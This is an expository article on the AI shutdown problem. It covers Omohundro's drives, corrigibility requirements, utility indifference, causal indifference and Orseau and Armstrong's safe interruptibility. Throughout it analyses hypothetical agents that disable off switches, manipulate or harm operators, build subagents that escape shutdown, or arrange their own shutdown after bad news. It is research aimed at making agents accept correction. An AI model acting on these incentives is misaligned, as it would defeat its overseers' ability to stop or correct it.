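# Utility Indifference and Objective Uncertainty: Two 2016 Accounts of Why a Machine Would Accept Shutdown

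## The shutdown problem before 2016

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when its operators tell it to, and that neither prevents nor provokes that instruction. An agent, in this literature, is any system that chooses actions to pursue an objective; many papers call it a robot or a machine. In 2016 two groups of researchers published formal accounts of why an agent that maximises expected utility would let a human switch it off. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied agents that learn from experience, and built on Armstrong's earlier idea of utility indifference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, studied agents that serve a human without fully knowing what she wants.

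The idea of switching off a machine as a safeguard goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke in a radio address of "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the phrase in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell quotes this passage in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). A working off switch lets people survive a mistake about the purpose, but a machine that competently pursues the wrong purpose may also have a reason to disable the switch.

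### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it weights each number by a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as the sum, over all outcomes o,

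EU(A) = Σ P(o; A) × U(o),

where P(o; A) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and follows a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and treats this as a case of maximising expected utility, with the total reward as the utility.

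Suppose a robot has ten cups of coffee to deliver in a day and earns a reward of 1 for each cup. There is a 0.4 probability that a human will press its off switch before the first delivery, which would end the day with a total of 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as one delivery, it then delivers nine cups for a certain total of 9. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore disables the switch. It would do so even if disabling the switch took as long as three deliveries, since 7 is still more than 6.

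The reward doesn't mention the switch or survival. The result depends on the gap in utility between continuing and stopping, and on the chance that the human will press the switch. It doesn't depend on stopping having a score of 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act is best.

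An agent does not have to calculate this in advance. Orseau and Armstrong point out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that a learning agent that expects rewards from a course of action may learn, over many interruptions, to avoid being interrupted, for example by disabling the button.

### Why most goals favour staying on

The general form of the argument comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he put online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their own utility functions unchanged.

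Omohundro's standard case is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained to a conference audience in March 2008 that the robot plays no more chess if someone turns it off, so its own utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. Actions that keep it running score higher, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring action will pick those. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve, including one that everyone would call harmless.

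Omohundro (2013) extended this example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot predicts that its operator will keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the operator becomes a useful step towards more chess, and a utility function that counts only chess gives murder no negative weight. The robot would also resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It might copy itself, or build other agents to carry on its work, so that losing one machine mattered less. These behaviours matter for shutdown because operators usually switch off a faulty machine in order to change it, and a switch that stops only one of several copies is a weak safeguard.

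In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that an advanced machine would maximise expected utility because doing otherwise wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. But this kind of consistency constrains only how an agent trades outcomes off against one another, not which outcomes it ranks highly. A perfectly consistent agent could therefore have a utility function under which obeying a shutdown instruction comes out best, and the difficulty is in writing that function down.

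Some commentators still rejected the argument, holding that an AI would have no reason to oppose shutdown unless somebody had programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that very smart people were still disputing the point, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the reply that no such instinct is needed, because even a robot that is completely indifferent between life and death as such must avoid death if death would stop it from reaching its goal.

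Russell made the point with a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. He wrote in Scientific American that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues condense his remark to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which has become the usual shorthand for the argument.

I would be easy to take the remark for a prediction about every machine with a goal, and it is weaker than that.

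Here, an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown if resisting has the higher expected utility, which depends on the probabilities and utilities involved. If the probability of a press falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the coffee robot expects 9.5 from leaving the switch alone and 9 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee what the switch does and can interfere with it. A few goals, such as being off by noon, are exceptions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares judged Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to supply a formal model.

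### Five requirements for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015), presented at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, was the first attempt to say exactly what a solution would have to achieve. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems.

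Soares and colleagues then narrowed the subject to a single button. They did not expect anyone to bolt such a button onto a real machine; they wanted a case small enough to analyse. In their model the programmers have written a utility function for the agent's ordinary work, which may contain mistakes, and a second one that favours shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function that meets five requirements:

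1. If someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. The agent has reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown instructions too. (A subagent is another agent or program that the first one creates.)
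5. In all other respects the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The first requirement is easy to meet alone, and simple software routinely meets it. The second and third are hard to meet together, as the coffee robot shows. Suppose its designers give it a fixed reward s whenever the human switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 6 + 0.4s. When s is above 7.5, this exceeds the 9 it expects from disabling the switch. But at s = 12, the robot expects 10.8 from leaving the switch alone and 12 from making the human press it, if it can do so without losing any reward, for example by pouring coffee on her. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that too low a value on shutdown gives the agent a reason to accept some loss to prevent a press, and too high a value gives it a reason to accept some loss to cause one. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives for this robot,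 but if the day's order rises to twenty cups, disabling the switch is again worth more than leaving it alone.

The fourth requirement is needed because a robot could build a second coffee robot with no switch, shut down obediently, and still meet the first three. The fifth rules out the trivial solution of a machine that never does anything, which would be safe to switch off. These last two requirements conflict, because checking that every subagent will obey takes time and effort. Soares and colleagues could not say how much of its ordinary work an agent should give up to do this checking.

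They found no design that met all five requirements. Their most developed candidate used utility indifference, in which a compensating term makes the agent expect equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It failed the fourth requirement and left gaps in the second and third. Writing the utility function for shutdown was a separate problem. The function must determine, for example, whether an agent told to shut down halfway through constructing a building should stop its heavy machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or spend days dismantling what it has built.

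Soares and colleagues also doubted two shortcuts. The first was to penalise the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The agent keeps its original reason to resist and gains a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalties do not cover. The second shortcut was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. They imagined an agent instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but unsure how to do so. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Within two years the Berkeley group had nevertheless built its account on uncertainty, but its machine treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about what she wants.

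### The main documents, 2010 to 2017

Utility indifference predates the five requirements. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, began with an AI whose motives are in doubt and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The detonator alone does not ensure that the AI behaves well, because the AI can plan to seize the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, without changing its other goals, so that it would gain nothing by seizing them. The corrigibility paper took up a variant of this technique in January 2015.

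Three of the texts then appeared within weeks of one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the safe interruptibility paper on 1 June 2016 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016), ahead of that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Russell's magazine article and the first version of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), are dated the same month. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The same group applied that game to shutdown in the off-switch paper, which came out as a preprint in November 2016 and at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in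 2017.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley called Orseau and Armstrong's results complementary to their own. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that the agent learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the agent uncertain about what the human wants, so that it expects to serve her better by letting her decide whether it goes ahead.

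## How utility indifference removes the motive to resist shutdown

A designer who uses utility indifference does not need to know what humans value or have a theory of how they behave. She only needs to be able to edit the agent's utility function, which may be mistaken and too complicated for her to understand. The method should work whether the human presses the button wisely, by mistake, or on a whim. It should also keep working as agents become more capable, because becoming better at seizing the button does not give an indifferent agent a reason to seize it.

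### The detonator and the random event

Armstrong's method is meant for a designer who can edit an AI's utility function without understanding it. In the detonator case he described in 2010, the direct way to stop the AI from going after the guard who holds the detonator would be to give the AI's destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion. This requires knowing what utility the AI gives to rebellion, and Armstrong remarked that anyone who knew this would want to set that utility to zero or minus infinity immediately.

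He applied the indifference to the outcome of one chance event, such as a quantum measurement. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described a concrete setup. A button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and a random event somewhere on the wire either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. Let h be everything that has happened up to that event, and let U(h, through) and U(h, blocked) be the utilities that the AI originally expected after h in the two cases. The new utility function v is the same as the old one, u, in worlds where the event blocks the signal. In worlds where the signal gets through,

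v(w) = u(w) − U(h, through) + U(h, blocked).

On average the first two terms cancel, which leaves U(h, blocked). If the AI expects 100 from carrying on and 0 from destruction, it now values destruction at 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. Armstrong proved that the probability that the signal gets through doesn't affect the AI's decisions before the event, so engineers can set that probability as close to 1 as they like. The AI may still rebel, but most likely without first capturing the guard, because that would add a step that could go wrong and the AI values being blown up as highly as winning.

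He recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant as the AI learns more. If the AI worked out that nothing could block the signal, the correction would require it to divide zero by zero.

Others had suggested giving the AI a false belief that nobody would ever push the button. Armstrong objected that "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define, and that planting false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. An indifferent AI behaves much as if it held this belief, but its actual beliefs stay accurate.

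An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the button. Armstrong acknowledged that it might dismantle the mechanism if it needed the raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures. In *Learning values versus indifference*, he contrasted this agent with one that is uncertain about its values. The uncertain agent has a reason to preserve the process by which it learns its values, but typically also has a reason to manipulate it, whereas the indifferent agent has no reason to do either.

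### Why a fixed payoff fails

Soares and colleagues model the problem in three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then observes, among other things, whether the programmers have pressed the button. Finally, it takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. U_N is the programmers' utility function for normal work, and U_S is the one that favours shutting down. Any obstruction or provocation happens through a1, before the agent knows whether the programmers will press the button.

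The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed amount c for shutting down if somebody does. The coffee robot has already shown that c can be too low or too high, and the model gives the limits. Suppose that the agent's default action is worth v if no press follows, and that a press follows with probability p. Another action costs χ and lowers the probability of a press by δ. Comparing the two expected utilities, the agent prefers to obstruct whenever

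c < v − χ − (1 − p)χ/δ.

For the coffee robot v is 10, χ is 1, and p and δ are both 0.4, so the limit is 7.5, as before. For an action that costs χ and raises the probability of a press by δ, the agent prefers to provoke whenever

c > v − χ + (1 − p)χ/δ.

If the robot can raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.7 by giving up one cup, this limit is 11. Any payoff between 7.5 and 11 is then safe against both actions. But both limits approach v as χ falls towards zero, and a more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people while giving up less. Soares and colleagues observe that the payoff must be closer to v the less the agent has to give up to manipulate people.

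The programmers don't know v when they build the agent, and v can change later, as it did when the coffee robot's order rose to twenty cups. If a loss lowered v instead, a payoff that was right at first would become too high, and the agent might try to get itself switched off.

### The compensating term

The 2015 construction therefore makes the payoff depend on what the agent itself expects. After a press the agent receives U_S plus an adjustment f(a1), and without a press it receives U_N as before. Indifference requires that for every first action

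E[U_N | not pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1),

where E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the expected value of U_N, given that the agent has done a1 and nobody has pressed the button. Rearranging gives

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The subtracted term removes the utility the agent expects under U_S, so the agent also has no reason to cause a press.

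By the last step, a1 is in the past and f(a1) is a constant, so the agent's choice after a press depends on U_S alone, and f can be calculated from that choice. The definition looks circular because the expectations depend on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on U, which contains f.

Suppose U_S gives the coffee robot 1 for switching off cleanly. Both obstructing the switch and provoking the human cost it one cup.

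| First action | Probability of a press | Expected U_N without a press | Expected U_S after a press | f | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Obstruct the switch | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Without f, obstructing the switch would be worth 8.6 and leaving it alone 6.4. With f, the robot leaves it alone. If the day's order rises to twenty cups, f rises to 19 and the robot still leaves it alone. (The obstructed switch keeps a small chance of working because the expectation after a press has no meaning if a press is impossible.)

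Soares and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind shuts down when it observes a press, because from then on it maximises U_S. They also proved that it will not accept any loss in U_N, however small, to change the probability of a press. Its expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed; a1] whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability drops out of the calculation. Until it observes whether the button has been pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and is sure that nobody will press it. If nobody does, it continues to maximise U_N.

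The method does not need a theory of human behaviour. The agent may predict well or badly when people will press the button, but the probability of a press gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the result with a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box she gets. The attendant promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. She should put all $100 in the red box, and she has no reason to interfere with the coin or to care what she leaves in the blue box. The blue box stands for everything that happens after someone presses the agent's shutdown button.

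### Subagents that ignore the button

Suppose the coffee robot can build a helper. Connecting the helper to the off switch takes a little time, so the robot expects 15 cups if it connects the helper and 15.1 if it doesn't. If someone pressed the switch, an unconnected helper would keep running. The designers consider this a disaster, so their U_S assigns it −1,000, compared with 1 if both machines stop. With the helper connected, f is 15 − 1 = 14, and the robot expects 15 whether or not the switch is pressed. With the helper unconnected, f is 15.1 + 1,000 = 1,015.1, and the robot expects 15.1 either way, so it leaves the helper unconnected.

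A harsher penalty would not help, because the compensation grows with it. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent accepts any loss under U_S, however large, in exchange for any gain under U_N, however small. In their example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not use any time or computing power to make the machines halt at a shutdown command if doing so set back its ordinary work even slightly.

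The page on utility indifference at Arbital, an online reference site, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with the argument that the fault lies in the minus sign before U_S. It gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because of that sign, anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation. By the same reasoning, an agent able to rewrite its own code would not keep its shutdown function.

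This failure is hard to avoid while keeping the guarantee that the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until it observes a press. A true U_N-maximiser would neglect shutdown, so the agent will too. Armstrong accepted that his agent would give up anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now. He said that indifference requires this, though it may be undesirable.

### Managing the news

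The other failure comes from conditioning on an unpressed button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 under U_N if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent will observe both how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed. It can just watch, or first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Then E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the compensating term makes the tails case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent has then arranged its own shutdown.

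This is consistent with the theorem about changing the probability of a press, which covers only actions that lower the expected value of U_N given no press. The arm raises that value by changing which outcomes coincide with a press. The guarantee is therefore narrower than the requirements that the agent have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. If an arm that pressed the button on heads were already installed, the agent would remove it.

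An agent that cannot press its own shutdown button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that humans press the button for it. If it foresees that they would shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change them so that they wouldn't. It would also take extreme gambles if it could arrange for the button to be pressed in all but the best outcomes.

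The trick with the arm does not work on Armstrong's earlier design, because that design makes a different comparison. The 2015 agent receives whatever it expects in worlds without a press, and it can choose which worlds those are. The 2010 agent receives what it would have expected after *the same history* if the signal had failed. If the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button, the same history with a blocked signal still includes tails, so it is worth 0. Watching and building the arm are therefore both worth 5. This holds only if the agent cannot influence the random event on the wire.

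Soares and colleagues mention another defect in Armstrong's older design, which is that its agent is willing to take bad gambles. The agent acts as if the signal never gets through, when it almost always does. Before the event, it would bet everything it owned on the signal failing. If the signal gets through, the agent loses the bet, but the compensation makes up the loss.

### From conditioning to intervention

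Soares and colleagues noticed that building the arm resembles a known fault of evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and expected the problem of subagents to be harder. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, examined a design that uses counterfactual reasoning, now known as causal indifference.

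To condition on an unpressed button is to ask what the world is probably like, given that nobody pressed it. To intervene is to ask what would happen if something from outside held the button up, whatever anyone was trying to do to it. The notation for an intervention, do(), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Up to a constant factor, a causally indifferent agent maximises

q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)],

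where q is a fixed weight, such as one half.

Taylor described a physical version of this using an imaginary three-sided die. With a tiny probability, a hidden mechanism holds the button up, and with the same probability, another pushes it down. Otherwise neither mechanism acts, and the button responds to force as usual. The agent's utility counts only if one of the mechanisms has acted, and in those cases pushing or shielding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either. If the agent later sees that the button is down, it knows that no mechanism held it up, so only U_S can still matter, and it shuts down.

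In the coin example, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not the agent builds an arm to hold the button up. Building it and not building it are both worth 5 under U_N, so the agent gains nothing by building it. The result for the helper also changes. With q at one half, a connected helper is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1 = 8 to the coffee robot, and an unconnected one is worth 0.5 × 15.1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −492.45. The formula has no compensating term, so nothing offsets the damage that an unconnected helper does after a press. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) confirmed, under certain assumptions, that causally indifferent agents refrain from creating subagents that would escape shutdown.

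The improvement makes the agent less effective at its ordinary work. Before the time when the button may be pressed, the agent pursues an average of the two utility functions, and Taylor expected it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knew which one applied. The designers must also choose q and the scale of U_S, which determine how much coffee the robot will give up for a safer shutdown. The 2015 construction avoided that choice by giving shutdown no weight in advance.

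Fixed weights are not enough if the agent conditions on the button instead of intervening on it. The Arbital page considers an agent that conditions on the button as before, but always gives the unpressed case a weight of 0.75 and the pressed case 0.25. An asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad under U_N. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every unpressed world, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a collision to 25 per cent.

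Taylor's title refers to two problems that remain under intervention. One is that the agent accepts a new kind of bad bet. In the cases it cares about, a mechanism sets the button's position, so the agent acts as if that position were unrelated to whether the human intends to press the button. In reality the two almost always agree, and anyone with ordinary beliefs could win the agent's money by betting that they will.

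The other problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. Suppose that people who press the button and find it stuck will try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent gives real weight to worlds where a mechanism holds the button up, including some where a human has just pushed it in vain. Bombs would reduce U_N in those worlds, so the agent prefers to prevent humans from using them, for example by psychological manipulation. Conditioning on an unpressed button gave such worlds little weight, because an unpressed button usually means that nobody wants the machine off. Intervention discards this inference, which defeats the arm but also leads the agent to prepare for humans who try other ways to stop it.

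Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring almost all of the actual probability, and was quite unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid this. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic. A commenter on the Arbital page objected more broadly that corrigibility ought to follow from some kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knew how to model, and that indifference only dealt with symptoms of its absence.

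### Five methods for three goals

By 2017 there were several indifference designs, most built for a particular problem. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) sorted them into five methods that serve three goals. Their paper uses rewards where the earlier papers used utilities.

Their example is a robot that should give wristbands to guests who look mature, then drinks to anyone with a wristband. Half of the guests are mature, and the robot judges a guest correctly two times in three. A human checks one guest in a hundred and fines the robot 1 for a wrong wristband decision. The robot earns 1 for each drink it gives to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it gives to a guest without one. It expects to earn about 0.50 per guest if it hands out wristbands as intended, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband. So it gives everyone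 a wristband, because its later reward depends on an event it can influence, just as an agent's reward can depend on a button.

One goal is to make the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. If the agent cannot influence the event, the designers can attach a different reward to each outcome, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call a compound reward. But an agent can usually influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. A "policy counterfactual" instead bases the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent cannot now change that, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But the humans lose actual control, since the agent follows the instruction they would have given to an idle machine. A "causal counterfactual" restores control by using rare events, much like Taylor's die. In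 the robot's case, these events are occasional human checks. The robot counts rewards for drinks only for guests whom a human has checked, so handing out extra wristbands is no longer worthwhile. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that, under this method, an agent that expects a human to press its button may still devote half of its efforts to preparing for a world where she tries and fails.

Another goal is "effective disbelief", which makes an agent act as if some event X will never happen. The designers multiply its reward by the probability that X has not happened. Someone whose losses don't count when a coin lands heads will bet any sum on tails, at any odds, just like someone who is certain of tails. If the wristband robot "disbelieves" that a guest will go unchecked, it behaves properly towards all the guests. It will still make bad bets, because this method makes it bet as if X were impossible.

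The last goal is a "seamless transition", in which the agent fully pursues one reward, R, up to some time and another, R′, afterwards. At the changeover, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to the most it could still have expected under R minus what it expects under R′. This correction has the same form as the 2015 compensating term. Armstrong had already applied that form to changes of goal in general, so that programmers could replace a utility function u with any other function v without the agent blocking or encouraging the change. The correction cancels what the wristband robot would gain later from extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to giving them only to guests who look mature.

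The correction is unstable because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expectation under R′. This gives the agent a small incentive to keep the correction, and its behaviour before the changeover is likely still what the designers intended.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, reduced the whole family of indifference methods to one expression. If designers want to move an agent from reward R0 and policy π0 to reward R1 and policy π1, they must give it a compensatory reward of V(R0 | π0) − V(R1 | π1), where V is the agent's own estimate of its expected reward. An interruption changes the policy but not the reward. Off-policy learning algorithms estimate the value of actions without regard to the policy they are currently following, so for them the two values are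 equal and the compensatory reward is zero.

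## Safe interruptibility in learning agents

A compensating term handles a single change that the designers expect. An agent that learns by trial and error may be interrupted hundreds of times while it is still learning the value of its actions, and it learns from each interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe compensatory rewards as a "first stab" at this problem, aimed at the bias from one interruption. Their own method does not change the rewards. MIRI explained when it announced their paper that utility indifference makes an agent indifferent to changes in its goals, while safe interruptibility makes it indifferent to changes in its policy.

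### The bias that interruptions cause

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it back inside, so it earns nothing. Its attempts to fetch a box therefore earn 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from these results will stay indoors and sort boxes. The shutdowns have taught it to avoid the more important job, although the human only wanted to get it out of the rain.

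This robot doesn't fight anyone or disable anything. It just learns to stay away from the place where people interrupt it.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, uses a counterexample to show that deleting every episode a human interrupted can still leave an agent biased. In the example, simplified here by ignoring the discount on later rewards, an agent chooses between action b, which is worth 1/2, and action a, a gamble that is worth 1/3 on average and 2/3 if it turns out well. Humans interrupt the agent whenever the gamble turns out badly. Once the designers delete those episodes, the agent's records of a contain only good outcomes, so it values a at 2/3 and chooses it, even though b is worth more on average. Humans then have to interrupt the agent more often.

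### Interruptions as changes of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption a change in the agent's own policy. When someone presses the button, the agent temporarily switches to a policy the designers chose, and its records look as if it had decided to behave that way. The warehouse robot's outdoor records would then show either that it carried a box and earned 1, or that it stopped, went inside and earned 0. None would show it carrying a box and earning 0, because it didn't carry one in the rain.

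An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether the history so far calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the robot is on the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
- The bound, θ, is a number from 0 to 1 that limits how reliably an interruption takes effect. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy, π_INT, is what the agent does when interrupted, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all movement.

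Let π be the agent's base policy, which it follows when nobody interrupts it. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h).

This is an interruptible policy. If θ is 0.9 and someone has pressed the button, so that I(h) is 1, the agent obeys with probability 0.9 and carries on as before with probability 0.1. The designers set θ, which is the probability that the agent obeys when the button is pressed, not the probability that a human presses it.

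Any policy can be made interruptible in this way, so building an agent that stops is easy, but keeping the interruptions from distorting what the agent learns is harder.

### The definition

Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this exact, suppose the agent runs with interruptions until time t, producing the history h_t, and is never interrupted after that. V(π, h_t) is the expected total reward from then on if the agent follows its base policy π, and V(π*, h_t) is the expected total under the best possible policy for its environment. Both totals are discounted, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is less than 1.

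The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of bounds θ that rises towards 1 and for which

V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0 as t grows.

The strong version of the definition requires the gap itself to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only its average over time to do so. Both policies start from the same history so that the agent isn't penalized for any earlier mistake that no policy could undo.

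The bound has to rise towards 1 because people want the button to work, but it must stay below 1 while the agent is learning so that the agent keeps exploring. If a press always took effect in some situation, the agent would never find out where its own choices lead there, and might never learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c/√n rises slowly enough for some standard learning algorithms, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a press takes effect 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits and 99 per cent of the time after 10,000.

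A button that fails one time in a hundred is a poor emergency stop. Designers can choose a smaller c, which makes the button more reliable from the start, but the agent then learns more slowly about the situations in which people press it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The problem disappears once learning is over, because the optimal policy is safely interruptible for any θ. Designers could train the agent first and add the button afterwards, but this doesn't help with an agent that must keep adapting to a changing environment.

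### Why maximising actual reward is unsafe

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state environment to show that an agent that earns as much as it can, given that people will interrupt it, is not safely interruptible. In state 1, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, a earns 1 and b earns 0. An interruption can happen only in state 2, and it forces the agent to take b. The discount γ is 0.5.

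Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5, so that interruptions force the agent to take b at least half the time in state 2. Starting in state 1, the same policy earns 1 at the first step and at most 0.5 on average at the second, or 0.25 after discounting. Further interruptions keep the value of all later steps together below 0.5, so the total is less than 1.75. Always taking b is worth more, at 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8.

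An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore takes b and never enters state 2. Nobody ever interrupts it, and it has no reason to change. Without interruptions it could earn 2, but it would still earn 1.8. This gap of 0.2 never closes, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition.

A safely interruptible agent would learn to take action a and keep entering state 2, where people can interrupt it. It would earn a reward of less than 1.75 when it could have earned 1.8. Safe interruptibility therefore reduces the agent's reward for as long as the interruptions continue.

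### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much total reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, they move one estimate part of the way towards a new value, equal to the reward r just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The algorithms differ in which next action, a′, they use to value the next state.

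| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] | The action with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | The action that the agent actually takes next |
| Safe-Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | An action drawn from the agent's base policy |

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. An interruption changes which actions the agent tries and how often, but it doesn't change the value that Q-learning assigns to each. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. If interruptions are part of that policy, they affect its estimates.

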